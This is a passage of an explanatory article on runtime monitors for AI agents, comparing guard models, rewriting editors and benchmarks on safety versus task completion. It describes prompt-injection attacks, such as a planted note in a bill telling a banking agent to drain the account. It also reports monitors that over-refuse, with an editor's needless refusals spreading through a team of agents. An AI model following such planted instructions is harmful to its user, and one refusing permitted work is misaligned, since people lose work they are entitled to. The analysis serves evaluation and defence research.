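# Can Monitoring an AI Agent Make It Both Safer and More Useful?

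## What a runtime monitor does and how harm and help are measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The tools may search the web, send email, run code or move money. A runtime monitor is a separate program or model that inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions while the agent runs and can intervene when something looks harmful. Some monitors apply fixed rules, while others use a second language model, called a guard model, to judge whether a request, text or action is unsafe.

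Agents need monitoring because they can take harmful actions, such as deleting backups or paying a thief, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, which the reader can ignore. But a monitor can also raise a false alarm, which means it intervenes against something harmless and may stop the agent from doing useful work. So developers want to know how much harm a monitor prevents and how much useful work it lets the agent do. Researchers disagree about whether a single scheme can improve both.

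The idea dates back at least to *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023), which describes a monitor for AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. The monitor, called AgentMonitor, scored each internet or file action for safety before it ran and halted the test if the score was too low. An unrelated system from 2024 has the same name.

### One task, step by step

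Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, ask a banking agent to pay the bill in a particular text file. Many agents handle a job like this with a loop called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, formalize the loop. At step t the agent has a history Hₜ₋₁, which begins with the user's request. It uses this history to write a plan pₜ in ordinary language and then pick an action aₜ, which consists of a tool and its arguments. The tool runs and returns an observation oₜ. The plan, action and observation all go into the history, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the agent decides it needs no more tool calls or the system stops it.

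A monitor can intervene at several points in this loop. The earliest is the user's request, before the agent acts. "Pay my December bill" looks harmless, so the agent opens the file.

The tool then returns a result with a payee, an amount, and possibly a line written by someone other than the biller. A monitor can check this text before the agent reads it.

The agent then proposes an action, in this case a transfer to a named payee. This is the last chance to keep the money in the account. A bank transfer isn't suspicious in itself, so whether this one is safe depends on what the user asked for and where the payee's name came from. The guard model that Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built for *ToolSafe* therefore takes as input the proposed action, the history, the request and, where available, the tool descriptions. It labels the action safe, controversial or unsafe.

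In a larger system, the paying agent may next send a message to another agent, such as one that emails receipts, and a monitor can check that message before it arrives. The monitor can also check the final answer to the user. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guard just before this answer is delivered and has it judge the reply together with the tool calls and results that produced it. A check this late can keep an account number out of the reply, but it cannot reverse a transfer made earlier.

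*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, sorts these checks into two groups. Input guardrails check what reaches the agent (requests, tool results, stored memory), and output guardrails check what leaves it (tool calls, replies, messages to other agents). Output guardrails take more time and computation because they have to wait for the model to produce something and then have more text to process. Not every developer can choose freely between the two, though. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents whose inner loop a monitor can hook into from opaque ones, such as another company's service, where a monitor can check only the messages going in and out.

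### Kinds of intervention

Blocking, the bluntest response, means stopping an action or ending the whole run when the monitor raises an alarm. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system, ends the run, an approach that Mou and colleagues call "detect-and-abort".

Rewriting lets the run continue but changes the text. One of the defences tested in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the user's request before it reaches the agent, so that it fits set aims such as security and relevance to the task. In post-editing, a second model rewrites the agent's message before anyone else receives it.

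With feedback, the monitor sends its objection back to the agent, which can revise its plan before acting. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a rule-based version. The monitor intercepts each proposed tool call, and if it finds a problem, such as a missing required parameter, it returns a note describing the problem and the agent tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the monitor permanently blocks the call and sends a human an alert with the whole history. The guard model of Sun and colleagues gives one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse. For an update, it sends the agent a written analysis of what is wrong with the plan and then checks the revised plan, up to a fixed number of rounds.

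A developer can also restrict the tools in advance. In the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. If the task is to summarize some emails, it may pick only the tool that reads them, and then it can't follow an instruction to send one. The filter doesn't protect the bill payment, because paying the bill requires the same transfer tool that a thief would want to use.

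A monitor can combine these interventions. The system of Kachuee and colleagues can allow an event, return feedback, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. When its guards disagree, the system applies the strictest verdict. Adding a guard can therefore never make the system more lenient, and the false alarms of all the guards add up.

### Planted instructions and harmful requests

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a request, web page, email or tool result to make the agent follow instructions that the user never gave. This works because a language model receives everything as text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Suppose an attacker can edit the bill. In a note signed with the user's name, he asks the agent to send as much money as possible to a certain account before paying the bill. Once the agent has read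 the note, the note stays in its history and can influence every later step.

Researchers call an injection indirect if it arrives through a tool result, as here, and direct if it is in the user's own request. Sun and colleagues regard direct injection mainly as a stress test, since attackers can rarely edit what a user types.

A harmful request differs from an injection because the user is the attacker. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which the user tells the agent to find a passport forger and place an order. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, Q_ben is a legitimate task and Q_adv is a malicious one. A direct injection turns the request into Q_ben + Q_adv, an indirect injection leaves the request unchanged and adds Q_adv to an observation, and a harmful request is Q_adv alone.

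So only the bill case includes a legitimate task to save. If a monitor ends that run when it finds the planted note, the thief gets nothing, but the bill stays unpaid. If it ends the other run when it sees the passport order, it prevents the harm and no useful work is lost. An experiment made up entirely of harmful requests can therefore show that a monitor prevents harm, but not that it preserves useful work, because the runs contain none.

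### Three benchmarks

Most of the experiments on monitored agents draw on the same three test collections, all from 2024.

AgentDojo tests prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 legitimate tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues paired each one with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attacked cases. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 cases. Fixed program code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts and inboxes to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because it might be misled by the same planted text as the agent.

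Agent Security Bench has ten scenarios, including finance, e-commerce and autonomous driving, with one agent for each, and 400 attack tools. Zhang and colleagues use it to test direct and indirect prompt injections, poisoned memory, and hidden triggers in the agent's standing instructions. A task counts as finished if the agent used all the tools that the task requires.

AgentHarm is about harmful requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks in eleven categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by varying the amount of detail and adding hints. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For the passport order, it is a request to report a lost passport to the consulate.

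### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves his goal. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the goal was carried out, for example if money was transferred, while Agent Security Bench counts it if the agent used the attacker's tools. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

A low attack success rate can also result from a model's lack of competence. In the AgentDojo experiments, under 1 percent of attacks on Command R+ succeeded, but the model completed only 25 percent of the legitimate tasks when it was not under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has taken hold. A monitor that makes an agent less competent could lower the rate for the same reason.

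For this reason, researchers report task completion alongside attack success. Completion without attack, which papers call benign or clean utility, is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes when nobody interferes. Completion under attack, or utility under attack, is the share it finishes while an attack is present. AgentDojo counts a task toward utility under attack only if the agent solves it without any side effects that serve the attacker. Under this definition, an agent that pays a bill as asked but then transfers the rest of the user's money to the attacker gets no credit for paying the bill.

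Zhang and colleagues also combine safety and usefulness into one score, net resilient performance, which is completion without attack multiplied by (1 − attack success rate). Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished every task, but 56 percent of the attacks on it succeeded, so its score is about 44 percent. Only 19 percent of attacks on Mixtral-8x7B succeeded, but it finished no tasks, so its score is zero. The score is useful for choosing between models but of little use for evaluating monitors, because Zhang and colleagues measure completion with no attack and no defence present. Measuring a monitor's effect on usefulness requires running the legitimate tasks again with the monitor switched on.

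Refusal rate is the share of tasks the agent declines. A high rate means safety when the requests are harmful, but lost work when they are harmless. AgentHarm uses a language model to check all of the agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refuse only after running several tools.

The harm score, also from AgentHarm, measures how far the agent got with a malicious task. For the passport order, the grading code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, used the right email address, and asked for a passport in the email. It gives partial credit for partial success. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't want to count an attack as a success when the agent agrees to help and then produces nonsense, so their score depends on skill as well as willingness. A monitor can therefore lower the harm score just by making the agent less competent. Running the harmless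 counterparts shows whether this happened, but some studies omit them. Mou and colleagues, for example, use only the harmful tasks, so their AgentHarm results measure only harm, and they rely on the other two benchmarks to measure usefulness.

When researchers test a guard model without an agent to protect, they mostly report recall (the share of unsafe cases it catches) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). Both measure how accurately the guard flags cases, but only task completion and attack success measure what the agent does after a flag.

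### Two meanings of "raises both"

When a paper reports that a monitor makes an agent both safer and more useful, the result depends heavily on which unmonitored agent was the baseline.

The baseline may be an agent under attack. In the AgentDojo experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, finished 69 percent of the tasks without an attack and 50 percent with one, and the attacker succeeded in 48 percent of cases. Most of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of completion under attack. A monitor that only deleted the planted text would reduce attack success to zero and return completion to near 69 percent. Both numbers would improve, although the agent would be no better at its job than it was before the attack.

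The agent may instead be doing ordinary work, where the starting point is 69 percent and there is no planted text to delete. The monitor can then add finished tasks only by catching the agent's own errors, like the missing parameter in *GuardianAgentBench*, and it loses some whenever the agent fails to recover from a false alarm. Without an attacker, harm means accidents, such as a transfer to the wrong payee. Improving both safety and usefulness is much harder in this setting.

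Some researchers deliberately set a lower goal. Kachuee and colleagues try to minimize attack success while keeping the completion rate without attack at or above the lower end of the unmonitored agent's 95 percent confidence interval. An agent that completes 69 percent of tasks unmonitored, with a margin of 3.6 points either way, could therefore drop to 65.4 percent with a monitor and still pass. This is a sensible engineering target, but a monitor can meet it while making ordinary work slightly worse.

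The same monitor can easily raise task completion when the agent is under attack and lower it when there is no attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor raises completion under attack from 50 to 60 percent and lowers completion without attack from 69 to 62 percent. If a share q of all runs comes under attack, overall completion changes by 10q − 7(1 − q) percentage points, which is a gain only if q is above 7/17, or about 41 percent. That would be an unusually high attack rate. However, this calculation counts only completed tasks, and many people would accept a few unpaid bills to avoid having their account emptied.

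## The AgentMonitor experiment: rewriting agents' messages

A monitor that rewrites an agent's messages could remove what is harmful and keep what is useful. In *AgentMonitor*, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a team of agents that write to one another. According to the abstract, the monitored team produced 6.2 percent less harmful content and 1.8 percent more helpful content on average. Later in the paper, however, Chan and colleagues write that improving both at once is challenging. The two claims come from the same table of results but concern different rewriting models.

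### The wrapper and the team

AgentMonitor is a wrapper, code that a developer puts around each agent in an existing team by adding one line to the team's program. It records each agent's inputs and outputs, and it can also change messages because they all pass through it. It can edit a message before an agent reads it (pre-editing) or after an agent writes it (post-editing). Chan and colleagues tested only post-editing, with a second model as the editor that rewrites the message. If agent A normally writes to agent B, the chain A → B becomes A → editor → B.

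Chan and colleagues built the wrapper largely to predict how well a team of agents will do. They ran differently configured teams on coding, general-knowledge and maths problems, collected 1,796 results, and fitted a statistical model to them. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the real scores when the test teams and tasks resembled those in the training data, and about 0.58 when they didn't. They used the editor only in a separate experiment on safety.

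The team in that experiment had three agents. One had instructions to give harmless answers, one to give helpful answers, and one to summarize what the others wrote. Chan and colleagues then made a sabotaged version of the team by adding a malicious agent with instructions to give harmful and unhelpful answers.

All the agents ran on u8B, which an appendix identifies as an uncensored version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained the original to refuse harmful requests, but an outside developer altered it to comply with almost any request. So even the agent in charge of harmlessness ran on a model that seldom refuses.

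Chan and colleagues tried two models as editors on the sabotaged team: u8B, the uncensored model the agents also ran on, and the standard Llama3-8B-Instruct, which still refuses harmful requests. In the main test, the editor rewrote all four agents' messages.

Chan and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three public collections of requests that a well-behaved model should treat with suspicion: BeaverTails, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. One prompt asks for ways to use opioids for pain without a prescription. The team of agents only had to write an answer, so the experiment didn't test actions such as paying a bill or sending an email.

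### Net wins

To score the team, Chan and colleagues compared its answer to each prompt with the answer of a single model working alone. They did this with three comparison models: u8B, the standard Llama3-8B, and the larger Llama3-70B. A language model acted as judge and made two separate decisions, one on which answer was more harmful and one on which was more helpful. The score for each quality is

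ω = (N_w − N_l) / (N_w + N_l + N_e) × 100%,

where N_w, N_l and N_e are the numbers of prompts on which the team won, lost and drew. A team that wins 30 comparisons, loses 60 and draws 10 scores −30. The scale runs from −100 to +100, and a higher score is better for both qualities. (The table of results prints decimals, so −0.25 there means −25 points.)

The 6.2 percent figure is therefore a change of 6.2 points on a 200-point scale. Turning about three losses in every hundred comparisons into wins would produce that change. This is not the same as a 6.2 percent reduction in harmful content, as stated in the abstract.

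### What each editor changed

The malicious agent lowered the team's harmlessness score most on AdvBench, where it fell from 94 to −3 against u8B. The team already scored poorly on the other two sets, and against u8B its score fell from −8 to −25 on BeaverTails and from 16 to −4 on MaliciousInstruct. Helpfulness against the same model fell by 2 to 12 points.

Each team has nine harmlessness scores and nine helpfulness scores, one for each pairing of the three prompt sets with the three comparison models. Adding the uncensored editor to the sabotaged team raised harmlessness by an average of 6.2 points and helpfulness by 1.8, which are exactly the numbers in the abstract. The abstract therefore reports the editor that barely worked and omits the standard editor, which on average raised harmlessness by about 61 points and lowered helpfulness by about 8.

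The following changes are arithmetic on the printed scores, in points, with each entry averaged over the three comparison models.

| Prompt set | Uncensored editor: harmlessness | Uncensored editor: helpfulness | Standard editor: harmlessness | Standard editor: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +8.7 | −4.0 | +33.0 | −14.7 |
| AdvBench | +6.3 | +3.0 | +82.0 | +11.3 |
| MaliciousInstruct | +3.7 | +6.3 | +68.0 | −20.7 |
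| All three | +6.2 | +1.8 | +61.0 | −8.0 |

Both editors' effects varied across test sets and comparison models. On BeaverTails, the uncensored editor lowered helpfulness against all three comparison models, so the headline joint gain in safety and helpfulness is missing from one of the three sets. The standard editor's rise in helpfulness on AdvBench comes only from the comparison with Llama3-8B, where the score went from −15 to +41. Against u8B and Llama3-70B, it fell by 2 and 20 points. A missing minus sign in the table would explain the jump, but that is a guess. The standard editor lowered helpfulness in all eight of its other comparisons across the three sets, by an average of 16 points.

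The uncensored editor's gains are also fragile. Nearly all of its improvement in harmlessness comes from the comparison with u8B, where it averages 16 points. Against the two models that still refuse, the improvement is between 1 and 2 points, and on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct the edited team still lost to them on harm for nearly every prompt. The nine changes in helpfulness range from −6 to +11, with an average gain of 1.8 points. Chan and colleagues report no margins of error, but a score of about −25 from 100 prompts has a standard error of roughly 10 points if draws are rare. Chance alone could therefore account for these changes, and they don't show that this editor made the team more helpful.

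All of these changes are measured against a team with a saboteur in it. Compared with the original team of three, the sabotaged team with the uncensored editor was on average 29 points worse on harmlessness and 8 points worse on helpfulness. That editor undid only a small part of the damage. With the standard editor, the sabotaged team was 26 points more harmless than the original team but 18 points less helpful. On average, neither editor made the sabotaged team better than the original on both measures. Chan and colleagues did not put an editor on the original team, so their experiment doesn't show how much editing worsens the work of a team with no saboteur.

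### Where the editor sits

Chan and colleagues also tried placing the uncensored editor after just one agent at a time. It helped little when placed after the malicious agent, which they take as evidence that interactions among all the agents matter. By the time the editor has toned down one message, other agents that seldom refuse may have written something just as bad.

Placing the editor only after the summarizer worked better. Averaged as before, harmlessness rose by 7.7 points and helpfulness by 4.8. Both figures are higher than when the editor rewrote every agent's messages, and the team needed one rewrite instead of four. The differences are small compared with the likely noise, but the result makes sense because the user reads the summarizer's text, so harmful content from any other agent has to pass through it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a future version could switch editing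 on only when needed, which would also reduce delays.

One MaliciousInstruct row in these results is probably a copying error, because all six of its scores are identical to those for BeaverTails. The other MaliciousInstruct rows have harmlessness scores of −99 or −100 against Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, while this one has −80 and −81, which are typical of BeaverTails. The row is for one of the other agents, so it doesn't affect the summarizer's averages.

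### Why the standard editor cost helpfulness

Chan and colleagues blame the limited ability of the editing model. Their examples partly support this, since a more capable editor would presumably have noticed the problems that this one missed. For the opioid question, one agent's draft listed "Buy them illegally" as an option, and the uncensored editor changed "illegally" to "legally" and left most of the rest as it was. It also barely changed the malicious agent's suggestion to steal the drugs from someone with a prescription.

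The standard editor failed in a different way, often replacing a message with a sentence beginning "I cannot". The next agent then copied the refusal, even though that agent ran on the uncensored model. In a chain of agents, one unnecessary refusal can spread to the final answer. The editor did better when a user asked about taking methamphetamine to stay awake. It removed the names of particular drugs from the summarizer's answer and left harmless advice that was still useful.

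However, the experiment doesn't really test ability, because the two editors are the same size and derived from the same model. They differ mainly in that one refuses and the other seldom does, and helpfulness fell with the one that refuses. Chan and colleagues could have tested their explanation by using Llama3-70B as an editor, since they were already running it as a comparison model.

The scoring may also explain part of the loss. The prompts invite harm, and the judge was told to treat helpfulness and safety as unrelated and to disregard safety when scoring helpfulness. If a user asks how to steal prescription drugs, a judge following these instructions should rate a workable plan as more helpful than a refusal. A monitor that correctly replaced every such plan with a refusal would therefore score badly on helpfulness. Some of the 8 lost points may come from refusals that most people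 would want.

Still, the scores don't fully fit this account. On AdvBench, the sabotaged team lost to Llama3-8B on harmlessness for almost every prompt, which suggests that the team complied where Llama3-8B refused. If refusals always lost on helpfulness, the team should have easily won the helpfulness comparison, but it scored −15. Perhaps the judge failed to ignore safety, or perhaps the team's answers were poor even as harmful advice, since the malicious agent was also trying to be unhelpful. The harmlessness verdicts are questionable too. In the methamphetamine example with the uncensored editor, the final answer recommended caffeine, more sleep, exercise, and prescription medication only under a doctor's guidance, yet it still counted as harmful. Chan and colleagues do not name the model used as the judge.

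There are better ways to score helpfulness on harmful prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give the most useful safe answer, grades helpfulness only for answers that first pass a safety check. A reply that declines to help with a theft but explains how to see a doctor can then earn a good grade, while a plan for the theft gets no grade. Under this scoring, the new training raised helpfulness most on prompts with malicious intent, although safety got slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. The scoring method also has a weakness, because it averages each model's grade over only that model's safe answers, so two models may be graded on different prompts.

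Even so, harmful prompts contain no legitimate work for a monitor to disrupt, however a judge grades the answers. Chan and colleagues used ordinary coding and maths problems in the first half of their paper, but they did not run the teams on those problems with the editor switched on.

### The correction model behind it

Chan and colleagues took the idea of post-editing partly from a study with much more encouraging results. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to correct the answers of other models. Each training example has a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c, which GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat or a human annotator wrote according to set principles. Training adjusts the correcting model μ to minimize

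−E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)],

which means making the corrected answer as probable as possible once the model has read the question and the original answer. If the original already met the principles, it stayed unchanged in the training data, and Ji and colleagues also began the training with examples of plain copying. The model therefore learned to leave good answers alone, as any monitor must if it is to avoid false alarms.

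The researchers tested an Aligner with 7 billion parameters on 11 chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The abstract gives average improvements of 68.9 percent in helpfulness and 23.8 percent in harmlessness, but the results section gives 21.9 percent for helpfulness. The two helpfulness figures come from different test sets. The 68.9 percent figure is the mean of the average gains on empathetic replies (82.5 percent) and dialogue summaries (55.2 percent). The 21.9 percent figure is the mean of the gains on two sets of harmful questions (27.6 and 16.1 percent). The harmlessness figure comes from those same harmful questions, so 21.9 percent is the fair helpfulness figure to report with it.

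These percentages are also net wins, here of the corrected answer over the original. Ji and colleagues used the formula that Chan and colleagues later adopted, and gave their judge nearly the same instructions, including to disregard safety. Across three sizes of Aligner, 11 models and the two sets of harmful questions, helpfulness fell in only 3 of 66 comparisons and harmlessness never fell, so harmful prompts and this kind of scoring don't lower helpfulness on their own. The judging was also more careful. GPT-4 had to reason before giving a verdict and human annotators then checked the result, whereas the judge in the AgentMonitor experiment had to give its verdict and nothing else.

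Some of the joint gain came from repairing poor answers. GPT-4 sometimes gave refusals that scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Aligner improved them by adding information. Claude 2 gained 58 and 69 points in helpfulness on the two harmful sets. Llama2-70B-Chat had less to gain because it was already very safe. Its harmlessness rose by only 2 and 4 points, and its helpfulness rose by 5 on one set and fell by 7 on the other.

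But excessive caution in the original answers can't be the whole explanation, because Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, also improved greatly. It gained 35 and 38 points in helpfulness and 47 and 71 in harmlessness. Its lack of safety training makes it the nearest counterpart to the uncensored model in the AgentMonitor experiment, where the standard editor greatly improved safety but reduced helpfulness.

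One difference is that the Aligner was trained to correct answers, while the AgentMonitor editors had only a prompt. Yet Ji and colleagues also had four models revise their own answers using prompts alone, in two different ways, and six of the eight combinations improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. (In the other two, Beaver-7B lost 11.6 points of harmlessness and Llama2-13B-Chat lost half a point of helpfulness.) A more important difference seems to be that the Aligner corrects one answer before it reaches the user, while an AgentMonitor editor works inside a chain in which a saboteur keeps adding text and a refusal can spread from one agent to the next. No one has put a trained Aligner into the sabotaged team to separate these causes.

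Chan and colleagues cite *Aligner* to show that improving both qualities at once is difficult, which is odd given that paper's main result. An experiment in its appendix supports the point better. Ji and colleagues trained the models themselves on the Aligner's corrections. Alpaca-7B improved on both qualities when it learned to imitate the corrected answers, but reinforcement learning from preferences between original and corrected answers raised its harmlessness by 63 points and lowered its helpfulness by 39. Ji and colleagues remark that safety is easier to raise than helpfulness, because a model can become safer through "simple rejection".

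### Rewriting since 2024

Later work on rewriting mostly makes corrections before the answer or action is complete. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, and the original model continues from the corrected text. A correcting model with only 2 billion parameters improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by up to 41.2 percent and its harmlessness by up to 36.0 percent, though these maxima may come from different numbers of corrections. Both qualities tended to rise over the early rounds. Helpfulness then declined while harmlessness kept rising, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too wordy. So even a trained corrector can make answers less helpful if it intervenes too often.

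Another comparison supports acting early. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) presents SafeCoDe, a method that influences a model's choice of words while it writes about an image. As a baseline, GPT-4o read each finished answer and either kept it or rewrote it into a refusal or a safer alternative. This rewriting made the original models safer, but SafeCoDe was more accurate on a benchmark of safety in context and rejected fewer requests on a second benchmark. The models answered questions about pictures and did not act as agents, so the result is little evidence about long tasks.

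*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) measures task performance in teams of agents, which the AgentMonitor experiment does not. The paper's monitor watches agents as they choose their next action and intervenes when it predicts a mistake. Performance rose by up to 17.4 percent in a detective game, 2.5 percent on writing code and 20 percent in a simulation of sharing natural resources. The agents at fault are confused rather than malicious, and the gains come from stopping their errors before they reach teammates. Monitoring can therefore improve performance even when there is no attacker, although the gain was smallest on code, the most ordinary of these tasks.

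For agents that use tools, it may be better to rewrite the agent's private reasoning than its messages. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a correcting model for agents that operate a computer. The model reads the user's instruction, the history, the agent's current observation, and the thought the agent is about to act on. If the thought is safe and sensible, the model must copy it word for word. If the thought is unsafe or illogical, the model must change it into one that still pursues the user's goal, and it must refuse if the instruction itself is unsafe. The copying rule applies the Aligner's principle before an action instead of after an answer.

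*AgentBoundary* (2026) reports the strongest results for this approach. Its corrector rewrites the agent's thought, and the unchanged agent then generates a new action from it, which makes the method similar to feedback. In all ten combinations of models and agent software, the corrector raised task completion, both overall and on a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. On covertly malicious tasks, safety improved in seven combinations, stayed the same in one, and got worse in two.

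*AgentBoundary* also compares the corrector with GuardAgent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls with generated checks. On all four models tested, the agent was safer on malicious tasks with GuardAgent but completed fewer difficult legitimate tasks than with an untrained version of the wrapper. Unlike the AgentMonitor experiment, this one includes legitimate work that a monitor could spoil, so its gains in both safety and usefulness are much better evidence that rewriting can improve both. But the tasks lie near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, where an unmonitored agent is especially likely to go wrong.

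## The case that the trade-off is built in

The corrector in *AgentBoundary* raised task completion by giving the agent a better thought to act on. Most monitors only stop the agent. On one view, such a monitor can at best leave the agent as useful as before, and in practice will make it less useful.

A monitor that can only end runs can never increase the number of finished tasks, because every run it lets through is one the agent could have produced alone. If the task is to pay a bill, ending the run before the agent pays leaves the bill unpaid, whether or not the agent would have gone on to pay it.

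*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guards for AI agents, traces the idea to earlier work on ordinary programs. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program enforces safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. "The bill gets paid" is not a safety property, because halting the program can't make it true. In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and reinsert them. *What Can Be Enforced?* adds that agents are harder to guard than programs, because the guard may misjudge whether an action breaks a rule, some effects are irreversible, actions can carry unlimited data, and text from strangers can steer what the agent proposes.

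The argument holds strictly only for monitors that end the run. If a monitor blocks a single action, the agent can try something else and may still finish. Kachuee and colleagues describe a team of agents working on a programming task. A planted instruction made one agent disclose an identity in its messages. Their monitor blocked those messages until the agent sent one that didn't, and the team completed the program. But this depended on the agent finding an acceptable alternative, and the example doesn't show whether agents usually can.

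Even a monitor that ends runs makes an agent less useful for ordinary work only if it stops harmless runs. Four mechanisms explain why real monitors stop some of them.

### False alarms

A guard model typically gives each case a risk score and raises an alarm above some threshold. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined four combinations of monitor and dataset and found that between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of the alarms were on safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would have removed both.

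The share of alarms that are false is probably higher in ordinary use than in test collections, because harmful runs are rarer in ordinary use. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful runs and flags 5 percent of the safe ones would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85 percent of its alarms would be false.

The false alarms also follow a pattern. *StepGuard* (2026) sorts 307 false alarms from its own guard model and finds that 43.6 percent were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7 percent, the run contained something suspicious but the agent handled it safely. In its error analysis, *TRACE* (2026) attributes false alarms to words like "disarm" and "webshell" in runs that broke no rule. Paying a bill could set off the first kind of false alarm, because a bank transfer uses a sensitive tool whether the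 money goes to the gas company or a thief.

Formal rules don't necessarily solve the problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors applied to recorded runs caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

A developer can choose which kind of error to accept. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) discusses a guard model that judges whether the user has really confirmed an action. A strict setting lets fewer unauthorized actions through but rejects more genuine confirmations, and a lenient setting does the reverse. Better guards can reduce both errors, but once a developer has picked a guard, they can only reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

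### Accumulation over steps

A chatbot's guard checks one answer, while an agent's guard may check every action. If the guard raises a false alarm with probability a at each harmless step, and the steps are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n steps is (1 − a)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 percent and 50 steps, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, so about four in ten harmless runs of that length would have at least one false alarm. For 95 percent of these runs to have none, the rate would have to be about 0.1 percent per step.

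Researchers often score guards in a way that reflects this. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a run as flagged if the guard intervenes at any step, so a longer run gives the guard more chances both to catch an attack and to make a mistake.

False alarms tend to cluster in particular tasks, which weakens the calculation's assumption that they are independent. Some evidence comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), which tested an audit that compares each tool call with a plan written in advance. On AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, the full version of this audit flagged 25.0 percent of harmless calls. Runs are three to five calls long, so if errors were independent, roughly 58 to 76 percent of tasks would have at least one flag. The actual figure was 40.4 percent. Clustering means that the monitor obstructs fewer tasks,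 but obstructs those tasks more often.

### Legitimate and planted text in the same place

In the bill example, a monitor that withholds the file to keep out the attacker's note also withholds the amount due.

Blocking later doesn't necessarily help. Kachuee and colleagues compare several defences on a task from Agent Security Bench in which the agent is asked to research recent advances in quantum computing and summarize them. A planted instruction directs the agent to call a tool that steals a researcher's identity, and without a guard it does so. Kachuee and colleagues' monitor blocked the message containing the instruction, which prevented the theft but also ended the legitimate task. The guard from *ToolSafe* let the message through and blocked the call to the identity-theft tool. By then the malicious plan had replaced the legitimate one, and the agent never returned to quantum computing.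 Measured by attack success rate, both defences succeeded completely, but the agent didn't finish the user's task under either. With a simpler defence that marks off text with delimiters, the agent used one of the two tools it needed.

*AgentGuard* (2026) measures the effect on a larger scale. It adds a guard to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and runs 100 tasks that combine legitimate work with planted harmful steps. With the guard, the agent handled 62.7 percent of the harmful steps correctly, up from 25.0 percent, while its completion of the legitimate work fell from 49.0 to 42.0 percent. But in 100 of 300 paired runs, the guard improved safety without any loss of legitimate work. In 29 runs, safety improved but the agent completed less of the legitimate work. In another 25, it completed less of that work and safety didn't improve.

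### A monitor with less information than the agent

The agent has read the bill, but a monitor outside the agent may not have. *Kairos* (2026) describes such a monitor and notes that it can observe only what passes through the agent's input and output channels. It cannot see the agent's temporary files, for example.

A developer could give the monitor everything the agent sees, but then planted text would reach the monitor too. *Designing for Doubt* therefore recommends a guard model that runs separately from the agent, reads only the user's latest message, and answers one narrow yes-or-no question. Text planted in a web page can't fool this guard because the guard never reads the page. The monitor's lack of information is partly deliberate, since it makes the monitor more robust, but it also causes more false alarms.

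The audit that Shavit tested gives an idea of how many legitimate tasks a safety check can block. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to plan which tools the task should need. An attacker can't influence this plan, but it can leave out tools that the task turns out to need. The plans covered every call in only 84.9 percent of the attack-free runs. Simply blocking all unplanned tools stopped 16.2 percent of the legitimate tasks in the test set.

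Shavit then added a reasoning model that reviewed the flagged calls and could overrule the audit, but could not see any tool outputs. It allowed 23 of the 73 harmless calls and 1 of the 238 malicious ones. This barely weakened security, but most of the false alarms remained. They remained because the reviewer couldn't check where an argument such as a payee's name had come from, and it tended to keep the flag when the evidence was unclear. Shavit did not test attacks aimed at the reviewer.

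### A simple model

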